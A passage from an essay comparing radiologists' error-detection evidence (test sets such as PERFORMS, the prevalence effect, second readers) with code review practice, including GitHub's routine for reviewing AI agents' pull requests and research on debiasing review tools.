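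Some radiology departments also ask radiologists who are comparing a new scan with an old one to record whether they agree with the old report. This takes little extra time because they already have the old scan open. A developer editing a file could similarly note any problem in an earlier change to it. But such a system records disagreements rather than proven errors, and people may hesitate to criticise a colleague. It also misses code that nobody returns to.

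### What test scores predict

Radiologists can also measure their skill on test sets, collections of cases with known answers. Breast screening readers in the UK use one called PERFORMS. Miglioretti and colleagues cite a study of 39 British readers in which PERFORMS scores correlated at 0.29 to 0.41 with several measures of clinical performance. Squaring 0.41 gives 0.17, so the scores explain at most about a sixth of the variation between readers on any of these measures.

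Results from other studies differ on which skills a test predicts. One study of 27 American radiologists found a correlation of 0.41 between test and clinical performance for correctly clearing healthy women, but none for detecting cancer. Another, of 20 radiologists, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between clinical performance and two test scores that also counted whether readers marked the right place, but none for correctly clearing healthy cases. In Miglioretti and colleagues' study, only the test sets with fewer and harder cancers predicted how well radiologists detected cancer in practice.

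The tests may be somewhat better than these correlations suggest, because clinical performance is also hard to measure. Miglioretti and colleagues estimated each radiologist's clinical sensitivity from an average of 26 cancers, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even a perfect test would correlate imperfectly with such a rough estimate.

A test set for code reviewers should contain few defects, all of them hard to find. It would be useful for training and for discovering which kinds of defect people don't recognise, but it shouldn't be used to decide who is allowed to review.

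### Current industry advice

GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests sets out a ten-minute routine. The reviewer first judges how complex the change is, then checks whether it weakens the automated tests. Next, they search for new functions that duplicate existing ones. They spend three minutes following the most important piece of logic from input to output, then check security if the change handles untrusted input or calls a language model. Finally, they require a test that fails on the old code.

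Much of this routine matches the evidence. It sorts changes before the detailed reading and gives reviewers specific things to look for, which is the best-supported step. Searching for duplicates takes reviewers outside the diff, where some defects are easiest to see. Checking for weakened tests has no equivalent in radiology but makes sense, because reviewers rely on the tests to remove most defects.

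The guide also tells teams to run GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, first, so that the author can fix obvious faults before a person reviews the change. This is compatible with the second step above if the human reviewer doesn't see Copilot's comments. But GitHub sells Copilot, and the guide doesn't discuss whether a clean result might make people less careful.

Ten minutes is also short for a complex change, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who resolved a silent defect needed about that long for a single short function. A reviewer who follows only one piece of logic relies on the other checks to catch defects elsewhere. The guide doesn't mention independent second readers, seeding or audits, and gives no figures on how many defects its routine catches.

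One recommendation is to ask for a smaller pull request when a change touches more than five unrelated files or the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence. This may make the change easier to review. In a small experiment that split one pull request into two, reviewers raised fewer false alarms but didn't find more real defects.

### Popular measures with weak support

A generic 22-item security checklist didn't help reviewers who already knew to look for security problems. A short list of questions written for the specific change is more likely to help reviewers, because it can include problems they wouldn't otherwise have looked for.

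Requiring a certain number of approvals is also weak protection. Two approvals may come from two people who each read every line independently, or from one who did and another who trusted the first reviewer. The requirement is more useful if the second reviewer must submit their findings before seeing the first reviewer's.

Trying to make people look at everything has had disappointing results too. Becker and colleagues describe studies in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. This didn't make their searches more thorough or reduce the prevalence effect. Showing the display in two halves didn't reduce the effect either. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

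Tools to reduce reviewers' biases are at an earlier stage. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, built prototypes that offered advice, structured comment forms and a guided tour of the change, written by the developer who made it. In tests with a few developers, nobody who took the tour skipped any of the changes. But the researchers noted that the author's explanations could bias the reviewer, and they didn't measure whether any of the tools helped reviewers find defects.
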